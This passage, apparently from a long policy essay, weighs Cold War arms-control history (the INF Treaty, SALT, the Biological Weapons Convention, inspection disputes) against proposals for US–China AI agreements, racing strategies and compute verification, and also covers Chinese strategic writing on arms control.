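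**Gorbachev's own ideas.** Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), argues that nobody else with a chance of becoming general secretary in 1985 would have made the same changes. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces some of Gorbachev's ideas to Soviet scientists and their Western contacts. In mid-February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, told a Moscow conference that SDI would be easy to defeat and that arms cuts should not wait for an agreement on it. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum recommending much the same. Three days later Gorbachev announced that he would seek an INF treaty without waiting for an agreement on SDI. He also gave up the SS-23 missile when a more cautious leader would have argued over its range.

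Older colleagues, including Gromyko, went along with the February decision, so Gorbachev was not acting against the whole leadership. But Gromyko had not proposed anything of the kind in his nearly three decades as foreign minister.

Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates the American turn toward diplomacy to January 1984, when Reagan gave a conciliatory speech more than a year before Gorbachev took office. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington until 1986, wrote in his memoirs that Reagan's hard line had strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted to answer in kind. After the Washington summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he had come to appreciate how much personal relations mattered. Reagan's diplomacy probably helped Gorbachev believe that the United States would not exploit his concessions. It does not explain the treaty's terms, because Moscow made most of the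 concessions on intermediate-range missiles.

All four explanations are partly right, but they explain different things. American missiles gave the two governments something to exchange, and economic strain gave any Soviet leader a reason to want relief. Only the change of leadership explains the timing. Andropov faced the same missiles and much the same economy, but he broke off the talks and put more missiles in Eastern Europe. Chernenko resumed the talks but offered little. McGuire credits a conclusion that Gorbachev reached, without explaining why his predecessors, who had the same information, had not reached it. Including them would weaken the argument for pressure, so the omission favours racing.

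### Mallaby and a nuclear-style bargain

McGuire's colleague Sebastian Mallaby doubts that pressure is working. He backed the chip controls in a *Washington Post* essay in January 2023 but changed his mind after eight days in China in 2026, as he told The Wire China. Biden administration officials had told him that China had no memory of anything like the Cuban missile crisis and therefore little interest in AI safety. But in about 30 conversations with executives and academics, people kept bringing up AI safety before he did. He acknowledges that this evidence is limited. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything except accelerate.

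Mallaby thinks the United States has concentrated on the danger that China will use AI against it and neglected the danger that criminals and terrorists will. In the Cold War, he says, Washington dealt with the Soviet Union through deterrence, and with the spread of nuclear weapons through the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the Soviet Union supported. He wants the same division for AI. Both governments would review powerful models before release and stop their companies from publishing open-weight versions, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Other countries would have to follow, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. He would keep the chip controls for now but consider loosening them in exchange for such a deal.

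In the podcast debate, McGuire replied that the controls will have more effect as training takes more chips. By his figures, the Chinese company Huawei will produce at most 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. He said Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's and, according to Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times as good in two years. By 2027 or 2028, he argued, China might not have enough computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time. He conceded that the controls had large loopholes, including the rented data centres that Washington has since moved to close, but said that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large lead.

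These writers agree that the United States is ahead, but not on the size of its lead. Mallaby puts it at three to six months. McGuire put it at eight months in May and between six months and a year in September. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates two or three months, down from 12 to 14 months, over a period when Washington kept tightening its controls. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. McGuire, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, accepted that it was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere. His strategy depends on Chinese leaders becoming convinced that they cannot catch up, but they will go by their own estimate, and they now have plenty of evidence for an optimistic one.

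Mallaby's history also omits that the Soviet Union supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States and its allies were restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the committee whose record *Hard Then, Harder Now* examines. The superpowers could cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons without ending those controls because each had its own reasons for not wanting more nuclear states. That supports Mallaby's proposal to restrict dangerous models but weakens his suggestion that Washington might have to offer chips in return, so the omission favours the more generous version of cooperation. McGuire similarly said that parts of the idea could work "while in fierce competition". He also noted that China did not join the treaty until 1992.

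Mallaby reports an objection from his friend Jack Goldsmith, a legal scholar. Goldsmith raises the dual-use problem, which Sullivan also lists, and thinks it would be hard to define what a treaty forbids. Mallaby's answer is to control how companies release models instead of trying to list every bad use. This is sensible, but it would end the open releases on which much of China's AI industry has built its reputation, and many American researchers would object too.

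The Rhodium estimates suggest how much loosening the controls might shrink the American lead in computing power. If Trump took a more transactional approach and sent Chinese demand through American cloud companies, the lead in 2030 would be threefold if Chinese chipmaking did well and fivefold if it did badly. Under strict controls, it would be fivefold if Chinese chipmaking did well and 17-fold if it did badly. Strict controls would therefore widen the lead a great deal if Huawei fails but rather little if it succeeds, and nobody in Washington can know which will happen.

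### Pressure on Xi

The 1987 treaty is good evidence that pressure can bring concessions when a rival's leader already wants a way out, which is a narrower claim than McGuire's. It does little to show that pressure creates such a leader. Gorbachev came to power because three elderly general secretaries died within two and a half years, and his colleagues chose him mainly to revive the Soviet economy and the party, not to give up the SS-20s.

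China may not have a leader like Gorbachev for a long time. Xi has led the party since 2012, and in 2018 he had the limit on presidential terms removed. He could still reach Gorbachev's conclusion himself, or sign a treaty without being a reformer, as Brezhnev did with SALT. But McGuire also reports that Chinese military writers blame the Soviet decline partly on arms control concessions, so a Chinese leader is unlikely to take Gorbachev as a model.

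McGuire's plan also differs from 1987 in what Washington would offer. Reagan used the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles to put pressure on Moscow, then traded them away. Gorbachev could tell his generals that in return for the SS-20s he had removed the weapon they feared most. In his May article, McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks. Beijing might win modest limits on American models, but the restrictions that had forced it to negotiate would remain in place after it signed.

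## Cheating and inspection: opponents and supporters of a binding AI treaty

McGuire would rely on a Chinese promise only once the United States had AI good enough to catch China breaking it. Other American writers think a treaty limiting AI would be a mistake in almost any circumstances, because China would cheat as the Soviet Union did. Supporters answer that inspection can make cheating too slow to be worthwhile. The Soviet Union kept some of its arms agreements and flagrantly broke at least one, so what its record implies for an AI treaty depends largely on which of those agreements the treaty would resemble.

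### Aschenbrenner on breakout

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *the free world must prevail*, he calls hopes of a safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout, or breaking the treaty to get ahead, is "too easy". He expects companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, and thinks the first country to have it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. A lead of a few months might be enough. A government that took AI seriously enough to want a treaty would therefore also see how much it could gain by breaking one, and would know that the other government saw this too.

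Aschenbrenner argues in a footnote that nuclear agreements were different because the arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by building more in secret. If each side keeps 10,000 warheads and one hides another 1,000, the cheater has only 10 percent more than its rival, which can still destroy it. If both had cut to 100, the same hidden 1,000 would give the cheater 11 times as many. Aschenbrenner thinks rapid technical change has the same effect as low numbers, because a small head start soon becomes a large advantage. His dates are slightly off, since the 1987 treaty removed only about 4 percent of the superpowers' warheads and the deep cuts came after 1991, but his reasoning applies to those cuts too.

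Aschenbrenner would still make a deal eventually, but he first wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years. Once they are clearly going to win, they would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. This order is close to McGuire's. According to Situational Awareness, Washington handled nuclear weapons this way, and no other approach has worked. But the Soviet Union supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it was still catching up with the American arsenal. The best-known case of nuclear restraint therefore depended on cooperation between two rivals, neither of which had won, and leaving this out makes the case for racing look stronger.

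In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026. The predictions about computing and electricity did well, but most of the political ones had not come true. The government had not taken over the leading AI companies, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build superintelligence together. Dubach also notes that a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments can guard, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) can copy them without limit. Aschenbrenner's own plan faces this problem too, because the rules he would impose after winning would have to stop the copying.

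It is also unclear how much a country would gain by cheating. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, gives reasons why even a superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can keep their launch systems off any network, and a swarm of tiny drones sent to block missile silos would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. If so, a country that broke a treaty and reached superintelligence first would still have to fear its rival, so it would have less reason to cheat.

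### Versailles, battleships and anthrax

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, think an AI treaty would bind only the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China also trails in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States.

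Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing email without any change that an inspector could see. (According to a note at the end, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that makes this case.) Instead of a treaty, they want Washington and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled workers for as long as possible. This is hard to reconcile with their view that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", because denial also requires officials to know where the chips are. They cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Still, an embargo can do some good even if some chips get through, while a treaty might fail if a single large data centre escaped it.

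Dodge and Hochberg's main historical cases are the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control. Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Among many other breaches, Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Dodge and Hochberg correctly say that the Allies knew about the cheating and lacked the will to stop it. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927 and reported a good deal of it. So Versailles shows that detection is useless without enforcement, which is a different point from the claim that AI is impossible to inspect. Versailles also disarmed only the loser of a war, and hardly any German politician accepted it as fair. An AI treaty would at least limit both sides, and leaving out this difference favours the argument for racing.

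Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology, is a better precedent for their worry. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Anyone who wants Washington to share AI safety methods with Beijing has to explain why those methods would not also end up in weapons programmes.

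The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is friendlier to negotiation. Its article, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", appeared the week before the May 2026 summit and welcomed a dialogue on crisis communication and military AI. It warned against enforceable limits, arguing that a treaty partner can leave openly and start building, as Japan did when it withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty, or stay and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

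Japan's and Italy's violations of the naval treaty support R Street's case better than Japan's departure from it does. R Street says the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer recognised. But Japan gave the required two years' notice, and laid down the giant battleship *Yamato* only in November 1937, ten months after the treaty expired and a few days after work began on the American battleship *North Carolina*. For much of the 1930s the American navy was smaller than the treaty allowed, because Congress had not paid for more ships. Japan did start designing the *Yamato* while the limits still applied. Japan and Italy also built heavy cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, and the treaty gave nobody a right to go aboard and check.

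The Biological Weapons Convention is a much stronger example. Governments signed it in April 1972 and it took effect in 1975. It banned the weapons outright but provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

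R Street overstates two things. It says that the compliant countries never saw the cheating coming, but American officials publicly questioned the Sverdlovsk outbreak in March 1980, though they missed the size of the Soviet programme. It also says that the convention held back the countries that obeyed it, but Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention was signed, so the United States would probably have had none either way. A reader who knew this would blame Soviet dishonesty just as much but the convention less, so the omission favours the case for racing.

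### What Moscow did under the other treaties

Dodge and Hochberg write that the Soviet Union had "an extremely poor track record of compliance". Results varied a good deal with the means of checking:

| Agreement | Means of checking | Soviet or Russian conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Large secret weapons programme |
| SALT I and SALT II | Satellites and other sensors, and a standing commission | Main ceilings on missiles with MIRVs kept, with disputes over other terms |
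| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The same | One clear violation, the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Seismometers abroad | Accused of oversized tests, probably wrongly in most cases |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | On-site inspectors until 2001 | All declared missiles destroyed, then a banned missile developed after inspections ended |

The standing commission, which American and Soviet officials set up in December 1972, settled several early disputes quietly. The Americans complained about new silos that turned out to be for launch-control equipment. The Soviets complained that shelters the US Air Force had put over its Minuteman silos during building work blocked the view from space. The commission did less well after relations collapsed. SALT II allowed each country one new type of light land-based missile, and Moscow tested two, calling the second a modernised version of an old one.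 Soviet engineers also encrypted much of the radio data that their missiles sent back during tests, which made the limits harder to check.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a plainer breach. Under the ABM Treaty, each country could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside a country might help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction in central Siberia, pointing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites. It let American congressmen visit the site in September 1987, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Moscow tore it down before it became operational. Later Russian accounts suggest that officials chose the site to avoid the cost of building in the Arctic, and the military gain was probably small.

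American accusations could be wrong too. Reagan's officials said that Soviet underground tests had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 treaty. Many seismologists thought the officials were misreading the tremors, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 supported the seismologists. American conduct was also open to criticism. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have permitted much more testing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Moscow complained about new American radars in Greenland and England. None of this was as serious as Krasnoyarsk, let alone Biopreparat, but it weakens the claim by Dodge and Hochberg that American institutions ruled out cheating.

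For decades Soviet leaders called on-site inspection licensed spying, which is partly why the 1972 agreements relied on national technical means. Under Gorbachev, Moscow accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe in 1986, and then far more intrusive ones under the INF Treaty. American inspectors could at first make 20 short-notice visits a year. They also lived for 13 years outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage, so the Americans checked outgoing loads large enough to hide an SS-20. They X-rayed some of these loads, under rules that limited what the scanner could show.

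Those inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty over the dispute. Inspectors might have missed the missile, since according to American intelligence Russia disguised its range by testing it in two ways that each looked permissible. Still, inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared missile, and the worst known breach of the treaty came after inspections had ended.

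### Plan A

The most detailed scheme for a verified AI deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is a former OpenAI researcher who helped write an earlier, widely read forecast of an AI catastrophe. The new scenario recommends that the United States and China agree to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, which delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal.

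Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how the plan, which he helped write, would work. The US and Chinese governments would take joint control of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, then move nearly all of them to licensed sites where the other side's auditors could monitor how they were used. The project estimates that this search could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

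That leaves 1.5 percent, and the plan assumes that each government hides as much as it can. Kokotajlo's team imagined a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station and worked out how many smuggled chips it could run. According to Alexander, such a project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives an answer that also applies to Aschenbrenner. The declared data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden ones (98.5 divided by 1.5). If progress were proportional to computing power, and a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared data centres could do it in about 11 days. Kokotajlo's own guess is a few months. So anyone who thinks a small hidden project could win the race should be even more frightened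 of the present situation, in which nobody limits the large ones. This is a good reply, but there is still a danger that a hidden project would keep going after the others had stopped.

The plan's principle of "total research transparency" would also help a hidden project. Companies would publish nearly everything they do to train their models, and rivals would spot a dangerous experiment at once. But a secret project could read the same publications, and according to the scenario, a single published breakthrough would greatly help any covert programme. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in methods, though not in chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

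If the deal broke down, each government could destroy the other's newer data centres, either because it could withhold a code that the chips need to keep working or because the sites stood in a third country such as Mongolia or Canada. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that this has the same problem as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's MAIM, because a dangerous training run is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. It adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one government destroys the other's data centres. A member of the team replied that governments could handle disputes case by case and still be better off than now. The standing commission of 1972 is an obvious model for the missing procedure, and citing its record in the 1970s would have strengthened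 the plan.

Plan A's supporters make little use of Cold War arms control. Alexander mentions START and New START mainly to show that agreements expire, so the United States and China should finish what they need to do within a decade or two. Kokotajlo prefers the example of the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, when hundreds of officials were in constant contact while Soviet spies stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project. This comparison leaves out facts that weaken the case for cooperation. The Allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation fell apart within a couple of years of defeating it. The United States also kept the bomb project secret from the Soviet Union, so the alliance is a poor precedent for publishing the most important research.

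Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China, because a deal would be more likely if the United States had already regulated its own companies. He also thinks badly enforced export controls make verification harder. If smugglers have scattered chips across China, the Chinese government may not know where they are and so be unable to prove its good faith even if it wanted to.

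### Three inspections or seven

Inspection can fail even when both governments want an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain this with a trade-off between transparency and security. A government has to see enough of its rival's activity to be confident that the rival is complying, but the same access may also show it where to strike in a war. A deal is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other. Missile silos allowed this because satellites could count them without seeing inside. It was difficult or impossible for biological laboratories, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, and an inspector has to go inside to find out which.

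Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies this to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The paper begins with the dispute over on-site inspections that helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Khrushchev offered three visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors and Washington asked for seven, though the two sides also disagreed on other points.

Scientists could not settle the number of inspections, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year on Soviet territory, inspectors picked sites at random, and a visit to a real test site always found proof. Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. If Moscow had carried out one secret test, the chance of catching it would have been 6 percent with three visits and 14 percent with seven. With five secret tests, the chances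 of catching at least one would have been about 28 and 55 percent. Neither number of visits guaranteed detection, and both might have deterred a government that feared exposure. Seven visits would also have given American officers more than twice as many chances to observe the Soviet interior. Each government had to decide how much doubt or spying it would tolerate, and Daley treats both numbers as political judgments.

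In Daley's modest test case for AI, the two countries would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and monitors would check that they did. Neither country would have to stop training. He draws three warnings from the history.

- Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.
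- Better monitoring can mean better spying. AI tools that find a hidden training run can also work out a company's research schedule from harmless-looking reports, and a government has to worry about what future tools will extract from stored data.
- "Adequate" verification is a political decision. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a bomb exploded in a big enough cavern would make a smaller tremor. This was true, but digging such a cavern in secret would have been very hard, and they could always demand more certainty.

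Fear of spying leads a government to limit access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley suggests that monitoring systems should be able to separate proof of compliance from other information and produce evidence that the inspected country can check. He also wants negotiators to wait for joint tests of what the equipment can detect and leak before they take fixed positions. Scientists from many countries ran such tests for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades.

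Advocates of stricter agreements acknowledge the trade-off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, admits that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would give up the American lead, but recommends signing anyway because racing would be worse. Plan A also accepts the leak and would publish most of what an inspector might steal. That works for commercial research but not for military projects, which neither government would publish. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects particularly severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

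### Which cheating cases apply to AI

The worst violation came under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Opponents can say that an AI treaty would end up the same way because AI is just as hard to inspect. Supporters can say that a treaty should include inspections, since countries mostly kept to the limits on missiles that were monitored. The two sides are partly talking about different activities.

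A large training run is fairly like the radar at Krasnoyarsk. It needs a big building, thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so satellites can find it. A ban on research into better training methods would be much more like the convention, because the forbidden work looks the same as the permitted work and a few people can do it in an ordinary office. *Article IX*, a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It, tries to address this by stationing auditors inside high-risk organisations. It cites a science centre that grew out of the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Unlike China, the state that programme helped was collapsing and needed the money.

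So the biological case is strong evidence against a treaty on research but much weaker evidence against a limit on the largest data centres. Versailles matters for both, because a government that detects cheating still has to respond. After finding the Krasnoyarsk radar, Washington complained for six years and stayed in the ABM Treaty. It could wait because the radar was unfinished and both countries had thousands of warheads. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest here, because a training run may last a few months, and once a company has copied the finished model to other machines, proof of the violation comes too late. Monitors would have to report while the run was under way, and the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to respond.

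## The Soviet example as seen from China

Most of the American proposals put China in the Soviet role, a comparison that can be poorly received in Beijing. At a meeting there shortly before the May 2026 summit, Mark Beall, who wants a floor under the AI competition, remarked that the superpowers had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

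Beall opens his Townhall column with the story but doesn't name the speaker or explain the remark, which may have been a joke. If the speaker meant that arms control helped to destroy the Soviet Union, the early agreements fit that claim poorly. Moscow signed the hotline agreement 28 years before the collapse and SALT I 19 years before, and its nuclear forces grew enormously in between. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions of the late 1980s fit the remark better, and Chinese officers have written about those.

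On the same trip, Beall's contacts, who included party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists, also complained about export controls, limits on renting chips abroad and American blacklists. They then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk, which is roughly what the hotline and the naval agreement were for.

### What the officers wrote

McGuire writes that leading strategists in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for part of the Soviet decline. He names no texts, but two that Americans have published in translation match his description closely.

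*The Science of Military Strategy* is a textbook by 35 scholars for Chinese officers. Kulacki (2015), in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, translated passages from the 2013 edition, which he considers more candid than official white papers because it was not written for foreigners. The scholars write that large nuclear powers use arms control to keep their superiority and weaken opponents. They also credit it with helping to prevent nuclear war and reduce military spending, and call it "appropriate for this era". But they worry about timing, because China's forces are small and any limit would affect them more. They advise against acting hastily when the other side's motives are unclear. In the meantime, they want China to build its nuclear forces, because "actual nuclear strength is the foundation" for bargaining.

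McGuire gives Washington much the same advice, to get stronger first and negotiate later. If both governments follow it, neither will think it is time to negotiate.

The other text, *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, is a 2016 article in *China Military Science* by Ge, a PLA officer. Ge writes that Gorbachev was too eager for American support and made four big concessions. Gorbachev stopped linking cuts in long-range weapons to limits on the American missile shield, withdrew from Europe, retreated from the third world, and considered Washington's reaction first when he dealt with problems at home. Ge thinks these concessions encouraged NATO to demand more and "weakened the Soviet Union's status as a superpower".

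Only the concession on the missile shield concerns arms control, and Moscow probably gave up little by making it. In the rest of the article, Ge recommends confidence-building with the United States. He credits the 1972 naval agreement with making incidents at sea rarer and milder. He wants China to use private channels like the one between Kissinger and Dobrynin, take small steps before large ones, and keep the two sides' concessions roughly equal.

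A reader who knew all this would still expect Beijing to bargain hard, but would have less reason to think that only a huge American lead could get it to negotiate. If these are the writings McGuire had in mind, his omission makes the case for racing look stronger.

### Chinese accounts of SALT and the INF Treaty

Much of Wu Riqiang's argument in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* resembles Kissinger and Allison's. Wu, a security specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, considers the US–Soviet agreements effective. He says the superpowers shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war, containing crises, saving money and keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. He quotes Thomas Schelling on cooperation between enemies and describes how the two governments gradually learned where their interests overlapped.

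But Wu also includes episodes that Kissinger and Allison leave out. He writes that one purpose of arms control is to restrict an opponent's forces and steer the competition toward one's own strengths, which is close to Maurer's reading of the Pentagon. He includes the inspection clause that Kissinger added to sink the MIRV ban. He also reports that after Nixon promised Senator Jackson a purge of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its staff fell from 219 in December 1972 to 162 the next July, and by early 1974 only four of its 17 senior officials were left. A Chinese diplomat could conclude from this that an American demand for inspectors may be a ploy, and that Americans who negotiate a deal may lose their jobs for it.

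Ge attributes the agreements of the early 1970s partly to a shift in the balance of power, as American strength declined and the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons. This is McGuire's parity rule, but a Chinese officer who accepts it has a reason to catch up before signing any agreement.

Ge also thinks trade helped rescue the Moscow summit after a delay. In November 1971 an American delegation signed contracts worth $136 million for grain and $125 million for mining and drilling equipment. Thorbecke and McGuire would keep AI safety separate from trade and chips, but their Chinese counterparts could cite the Moscow summit, which produced SALT I, as a reason to link them.

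Some American scholarship supports the Chinese suspicions. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that Washington used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance in its favour during the START talks. The 1991 treaty followed the American idea of stability rather than the Soviet one, although it looked like a compromise. It set equal ceilings for both sides, so equal numbers alone may not reassure a government that has studied it.

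Chinese opinion of the INF Treaty is more divided than McGuire's summary suggests. A 2018 article from the Carnegie Endowment reported a view often heard in Beijing, that Washington and Moscow had both long been secretly preparing to leave the treaty. An article on China-US Focus, a website backed by a Hong Kong foundation, praised the treaty as a model of "trust but verify" whose inspections set an example for START. Ge treats it as the successful end of a patient, step-by-step process, even though he blames the leader who signed it.

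The INF Treaty also suited China. When Gorbachev gave up his last SS-20s, he removed missiles in Asia that could reach Chinese cities. China was not a party to the treaty and went on to build a large force of land-based missiles in the ranges it banned. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told senators that more than nine-tenths of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had belonged to it. Two years later, as the treaty fell apart, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, urged China to help with disarmament. Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese official, replied that Beijing opposed the "multilateralisation of the INF", as Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post.

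### Refusing a place in nuclear talks

Since 2019 American officials have repeatedly pressed China to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. Beijing says its arsenal is far too small for such talks and that the other two should make large cuts first. The Pentagon now estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, so the American lead has narrowed to about six to one.

Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, studied a decade of Chinese writing and found that many Chinese strategists saw the American invitation to arms control talks as a trap, meant to lock in American superiority and make China look bad for refusing. Many also thought Washington wanted to blame China for the collapse of New START. Hiim and Trøan consider this too cynical but not baseless, because American officials had made few proposals that would help China. Chinese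 strategists worry most about American missile defences, precise conventional missiles and weapons in space, and an agreement that covered only warheads would limit none of these. The Arms Control Association's announcement of a briefing held after the treaty expired, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), describes China's involvement as a priority for the Trump administration.

China also remembers being the target of some of the agreements that Americans now recommend to it. Beijing called the 1963 test ban, which Kennedy had hoped would hold back its bomb programme, "a big fraud". Wu recalls that in 1967 McNamara announced a limited missile defence aimed at China, as a compromise with an American military that wanted one against the Soviet Union. The same fear persisted after the INF Treaty ended, when Han warned in *俄美的核力量、核战略与核谈判*, an article on Russian and American nuclear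 forces and negotiations, that Washington and Moscow might agree to limit missiles in Europe and leave themselves free to deploy them in Asia.

Inspection is another difficulty. The 2013 textbook recommends "an appropriate degree of ambiguity" about China's nuclear forces, because an enemy who is unsure what would survive an attack is less likely to try one. A country with thousands of warheads can let inspectors count some of them, but one with a few hundred has to worry that the count will help an attacker find the rest. An AI agreement might cause a similar problem, because if China opened its data centres, Americans would learn how few advanced chips it had, where they were and how many had been smuggled in.

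Still, China has sometimes accepted limits while it was weak. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, when it had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. It hurried through a last series of tests before signing. Neither country has ratified the test ban, and American officials have since accused China of small secret tests. Even so, its signature makes it hard to argue that Beijing refuses limits on principle whenever it is behind.

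If Beijing applied its nuclear position to AI, the country with the most powerful models would have to stop first while the other caught up. Goldstein and Salib's pacing agreement would have the same effect if it set a common ceiling. Chinese negotiators could therefore accept such an agreement without contradicting what they have said about nuclear warheads.

### Tong Zhao on distrust

Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically stronger counterpart. The article connects this scepticism with the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which Britain and other powers made China open ports, fix its tariffs and give up territory. In this view, Chinese officials fear that an AI deal would slow China down or keep it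 permanently in the second rank.

Zhao gave a more bureaucratic explanation in an interview with The Diplomat (2020). He said that most Chinese strategists are unfamiliar with arms control as well as sceptical of it, that few people in China research constructive options, and that several parts of the bureaucracy can each block a proposal. This is slightly more encouraging, because training specialists is easier than overcoming the memory of the 19th century. Zhao's explanation also fits Wu's observation that China has never held bilateral arms talks of the kind the superpowers held.

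### Chinese writers who recommend the Cold War

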